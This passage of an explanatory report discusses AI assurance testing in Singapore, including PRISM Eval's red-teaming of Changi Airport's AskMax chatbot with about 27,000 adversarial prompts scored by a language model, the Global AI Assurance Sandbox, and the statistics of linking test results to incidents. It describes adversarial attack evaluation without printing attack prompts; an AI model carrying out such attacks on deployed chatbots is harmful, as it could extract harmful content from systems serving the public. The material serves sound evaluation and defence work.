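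The results of PRISM Eval's test of AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, were hard to interpret. The firm sent AskMax about 27,000 adversarial prompts, and a language model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval then reported the average number of steps an attack needed to succeed. But the AI Verify Foundation notes that the industry has no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the figure by its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with the language models on its leaderboard, but only loosely, because AskMax, unlike those models, has filters and its own documents.

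The firm AIDX met the same problem with a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes the chatbot's attack success rate as difficult to interpret without other systems for comparison. Some answers also fell in a grey zone that a better detector can't resolve, because whether they are acceptable depends on Malaysian custom and legal precedent.

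The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). Each project lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study, and taking part does not bring regulatory approval. In May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reported a total of 30 applications. This total seems to include the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies for 2025 and 13 for 2026. The newer case studies include a chatbot that gives clinical guidance to junior doctors and one that offers emotional support to children.

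The list of risks has grown too. When the pilot ended, IMDA's draft testing guide covered four: invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial attacks. IMDA's later *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* covers five. An application that passed every test in the draft may therefore not have undergone all the tests in the Starter Kit.

On 18 May 2026, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation could give operators more confidence in the second premise, that tests measure what they should. But accreditation concerns the tester's competence, so operators still have to establish that the chosen tests fit their application.

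### Whether better results mean fewer incidents

The most direct evidence for a suite would be that systems that do well on it later have fewer incidents. Singapore's pilot can't provide this evidence because the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA deliberately did not seek access to the test results, which may have made companies more willing to take part. The published case studies describe how firms tested and what they learned, but include no results that could be compared with later incidents. Taori and colleagues' study comes closer because it compares artificial tests with natural pictures, but it measures accuracy rather than harm.

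It would be difficult to study whether systems that pass a suite have fewer incidents, even with access to the test results. Operators repair or withdraw systems that fail, so the worst ones never go into use and can't have incidents. A system that passes may get more users and riskier tasks, and therefore have more incidents than a worse system that few people use. Careful companies may both test more and record more of their incidents, which would make testing look harmful. Researchers would therefore need the results from before release, the number of users, and a common rule for what counts as an incident.

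Studies of whether test results predict incidents would also need many systems. Suppose 30 applications go into use, and in the following year 1 of the 15 with the better test results has a serious incident, compared with 5 of the other 15. Even if test results were unrelated to incidents, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 17% of the time.

A single operator can learn more by comparing parts of one system. Suppose the bank serves 40 countries, and in January the suite flags 8 of them as weak spots for the fraud model. The bank records the list and releases the model anyway, with the same procedures everywhere. By summer the labels have arrived, and they show that 10 countries had unusually many missed frauds. If the suite's warnings were worthless, about 2 of the 8 flagged countries would be among those 10. Chance would put 6 or more of them there only about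 once in 800 times, so if 6 are there, the bank has evidence that the suite's warnings predict real losses. The other 4 countries had losses without a warning, so they are the places to look for the next tests.
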